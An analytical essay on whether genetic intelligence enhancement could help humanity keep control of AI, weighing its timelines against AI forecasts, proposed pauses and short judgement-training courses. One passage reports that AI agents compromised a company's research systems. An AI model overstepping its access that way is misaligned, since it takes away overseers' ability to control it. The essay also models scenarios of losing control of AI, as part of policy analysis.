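Most researchers start later than von Neumann did. The funding has also not arrived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was worth at most $4 million, so reaching $200 million would take at least 50 such rounds. Companies and universities also fund some of the science, however.

The plan depends on making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells. BioEdge's *Japanese scientists foresee artificial eggs and sperm in next decade* (2025) reports that Katsuhiko Hayashi, a leading researcher, expects embryos made this way within five to ten years. An expert interviewed by Brown University (2023) thought it could take a decade or two, with regulatory approval still to come. TsviBT's estimate of five to ten years therefore matches a specialist's optimistic estimate for this step alone, which leaves little time for the others.

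Some start-ups hope to edit embryos directly. But the editing tool may change only some of an embryo's cells, and a laboratory can safely remove only a few to check. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that this makes it almost impossible to know before pregnancy whether the edits worked. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has studied the problem, thinks a well-funded company could solve it for particular diseases in a few years. Safety data might still accumulate slowly because, by one estimate, fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would be certain to pass on one of 19 genetic disorders without editing.

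A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that strong enhancement is about 50 years away, and expects researchers to wait until one lightly modified generation has grown up healthy before they attempt gains of 20 to 30 points in the next. TsviBT thinks data from living people make such a full trial unnecessary. But no living person has a genetic score as high as the ones he proposes, so a regulator could reasonably insist on waiting.

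Strong reprogenetics could make a difference even if few parents used it. About 96,000 American babies were born through IVF in 2023. If 1% of such births used strong reprogenetics, and the children averaged an IQ of 150, about 230 a year would have IQs above 160, twice the number of American babies who would reach that level anyway.

### How fast AI is moving

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a child born this month will be 15 months old.

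People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

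Forecasts vary widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029.

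These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and people might keep control of very capable AI for some time. For someone who expects people to lose control soon after AI reaches that level, the table shows how likely enhanced researchers are to arrive in time. The table assumes the chance of losing control is the same every year.

| Even odds of losing control by | Chance each year | Chance of still having control in 2046 | Chance of still having control in 2056 |
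|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 16% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 2040 | 5% | 37% | 23% |
| 2050 | 3% | 56% | 42% |

Strong reprogenetics would almost certainly come too late if Patel's date is roughly right. It would probably still come too late if Erdil's date is roughly right, but the chance of it arriving in time would be large enough to matter.

### Is it reasonable to expect AI so soon?

TsviBT accepts that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AI able to take over the world arrived within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone can justify being more than 80% sure that it will. In the *FAQ*, he argues that today's AI systems got most of their abilities by imitating huge amounts of human work. They need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and he thinks they are much worse at producing good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up the most important research only slightly,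 because writing code isn't what holds that research back.

The argument from imitation is harder to accept now that AI has solved one of the Millennium Problems, since there was no human solution to copy. TsviBT could reply that a proof can be new without containing the kind of new concept he means. But his argument would then depend on the difference between new proofs and new concepts, and AI has done research people considered extremely hard whether or not it can produce such concepts.

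A commenter on the *FAQ* suggests another reason for delay. AI might learn to build its own successors without outside help, but still have to train a whole new model for each difficult new skill. It could then take many years to find a faster way to improve itself. On this view, people could still have some time left even if OpenAI met its 2028 target.

TsviBT also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AI will probably arrive first. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of AI that ends humanity, and enhanced people would remove the danger after 50 years. Getting them there in 40 years would raise the chance of survival by:

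0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points

If the chance is 10% each year, the gain is about 1 percentage point, which would still be an enormous benefit if the alternative is extinction.

The same calculation shows how much the plan depends on slowing AI down. If the risk is 10% a year, humanity has only a 1.5% chance of lasting 40 years. Halving the yearly risk would raise the chance of lasting the full 50 years by about 7 percentage points, much more than faster genetics would. It would also make faster genetics about five times as valuable. If nearly all the danger falls in the next ten years, as Patel's forecast might suggest, bringing enhancement forward from 2076 to 2066 would achieve almost nothing.

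### A visible alternative to AI

Enhancement could affect AI development before any enhanced child grows up. TsviBT thinks the prospect of human geniuses creating abundance would weaken the case for gambling on AI. He presumes the effect would not be very large, because many AI developers want money, power or status.

A commenter on *New cause area* doubts that the effect exists. The commenter argues that people are building advanced AI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and available much sooner than enhanced humans, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans.

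This objection is convincing for companies, because an investor who expects a return from AI next year has little reason to wait for a scientist who may be born in 2035. Voters might be more patient, but TsviBT roughly summarizes public opinion as about 30% in favor of using reprogenetics to raise intelligence and 70% against. A politician who asked voters to give up advanced AI in exchange for genetically selected children could lose support for both parts of the policy.

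### Pausing first

Most advocates want enhancement to accompany a pause. The Berkeley Genomics Project's funding application on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, describes delaying advanced AI as "the only hope", at least until humans can solve alignment. TsviBT answered "Both" when a reader asked whether he was counting on slow AI progress or on a pause. He also notes that Yudkowsky argues for enhancement in a world where people have already delayed AI, though not stably.

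A pause in AI development doesn't solve alignment by itself. TsviBT compares it to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which is worth doing only if somebody is also repairing the hull. He proposes human enhancement as the repair. He adds that if enhancement is the only long-term solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

The pause would have to be very long. The next table assumes that enhanced people need ten years to solve the problem, and that without a pause humans would lose control of AI in either 2030 or 2040. The date for a drug or implant is only an example.

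| Method | Work finished | Pause needed if control would be lost in 2030 | Pause needed if control would be lost in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or implant, ready in 2041 | 2051 | 21 years | 11 years |
| Strong reprogenetics, on TsviBT's estimate | 2056 to 2066 | 26 to 36 years | 16 to 26 years |
| Strong reprogenetics, on the commenter's estimate | About 2086 | 56 years | 46 years |

A course for serving officials needs no pause if it starts now, but it can't produce researchers able to solve alignment.

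A 26-year pause would have to last through at least six American presidential elections. It would also get harder to enforce, since people could keep developing new ideas for AI on ordinary computers. If those ideas each year halved the computing power needed for a dangerous model, such a model would need only about a millionth as much after 20 years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor almost everyone instead of a few giant data centres.

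A smaller difficulty is that a law limiting only the most advanced models could leave total AI research almost unchanged, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests. In July the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after finding that its AI agents had compromised its research systems. In August it restricted a model called Astra because of early evidence that its hacking abilities might be critically dangerous. During the following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of that reduction by moving work to other models.

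Some proposals would set much wider limits. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to a November article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law, and a US law would not bind other countries.

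On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The proposal sets no length for a pause, so a pause could last decades if safeguards proved very difficult. But OpenAI hopes automated researchers will also work on alignment, which would make waiting for enhanced humans unnecessary. TsviBT thinks alignment is too hard to solve quickly, so he would expect this approach to fail.

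### Two meanings of keeping pace

The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes keeping pace with AI to mean that humans remain economically and ecologically competitive. Someone trying to get a treaty signed could take it to mean making good decisions on a few important questions before people lose control.

Biological enhancement has almost no chance of matching AI's ability for long. Reprogenetics would produce a new generation every twenty years or more, while AI companies release new models several times a year. The possible gains from reprogenetics are also limited. TsviBT expects parents and doctors to stop at several standard deviations, because pushing any trait much further would endanger the child's health.

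Companies can also copy AI systems. Before June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its human researchers. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a person worked. The agents' hours are not equal in value to the researchers', but a company can double the number of agents by buying more computing power, which it can't do with people.

Whole brain emulation would remove some of these limits. Scientists would scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, where the simulation could think faster and copy itself. TsviBT expects this to take longer than reprogenetics and considers it very dangerous. Companies could learn how to build powerful AI from a partly successful emulation, and a mistake in the simulation could give the emulated mind values that no human has. Using emulation to keep pace with AI would therefore carry many of the same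 risks as AI.

Making a few decisions well is much easier than matching AI's abilities. OpenAI writes that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. As long as that is true, better human judgement can change what happens, even if those people are much worse than AI at mathematics or programming. Calibration training, diary exercises and AI advisers can help only with making such decisions well, because nobody expects a 45-minute course to make a person as capable as a future AI.

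### What small gains could achieve

The heads of the leading AI companies, their boards, the relevant ministers and their closest advisers might number a few hundred. Giving 300 of them Friedman's two-minute lesson on overconfidence would take ten hours of their time in total, and the Good Judgment Project's course would take 225.

Suppose ten critical decisions remain before people could lose control of AI, all ten have to go well, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of getting through all ten is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). The benefit of training depends on why decisions fail and how many of the failures it prevents:

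| Share of failures due to poor judgement | Share of those that training prevents | Chance that all ten decisions go well |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 34.9% |
| One-fifth | One-tenth | 35.7% |
| Half | One-fifth | 38.9% |

The gain is about 1 to 4 percentage points, close to the 1 to 5 points TsviBT calculates for getting strong reprogenetics ten years sooner. Both sets of figures are invented or depend on guesses, so they can't show which is the better investment. But they suggest that a small improvement in a few hundred people could matter as much as a large one that arrives decades later, and cost a tiny fraction as much.

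Even the lower figure may be too high. No experiment has shown that any of these methods improves real decisions about AI. Better calibration changes a decision only when it moves someone's confidence across a threshold. An executive who requires 90% confidence before releasing a model will still release it if training lowers their confidence from 97% to 93%. Ministers and executives also leave their jobs, so someone would have to keep training their replacements, and the busiest and most confident leaders may never attend the training.

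Staff at AI companies are easier to reach. Within weeks, a company could start comparing its safety team's confidence with outsiders' forecasts and reporting any large difference to the board. The comparisons would continue even if a particular executive left.

Quick methods could also help people negotiate the long pause in AI development that genetic enhancement would require. The negotiators already hold office or soon will, so children selected for intelligence can't grow up in time to join them. Any improvement in how the negotiators judge a rival's offer or design an inspection system has to come from methods that work on adults now.
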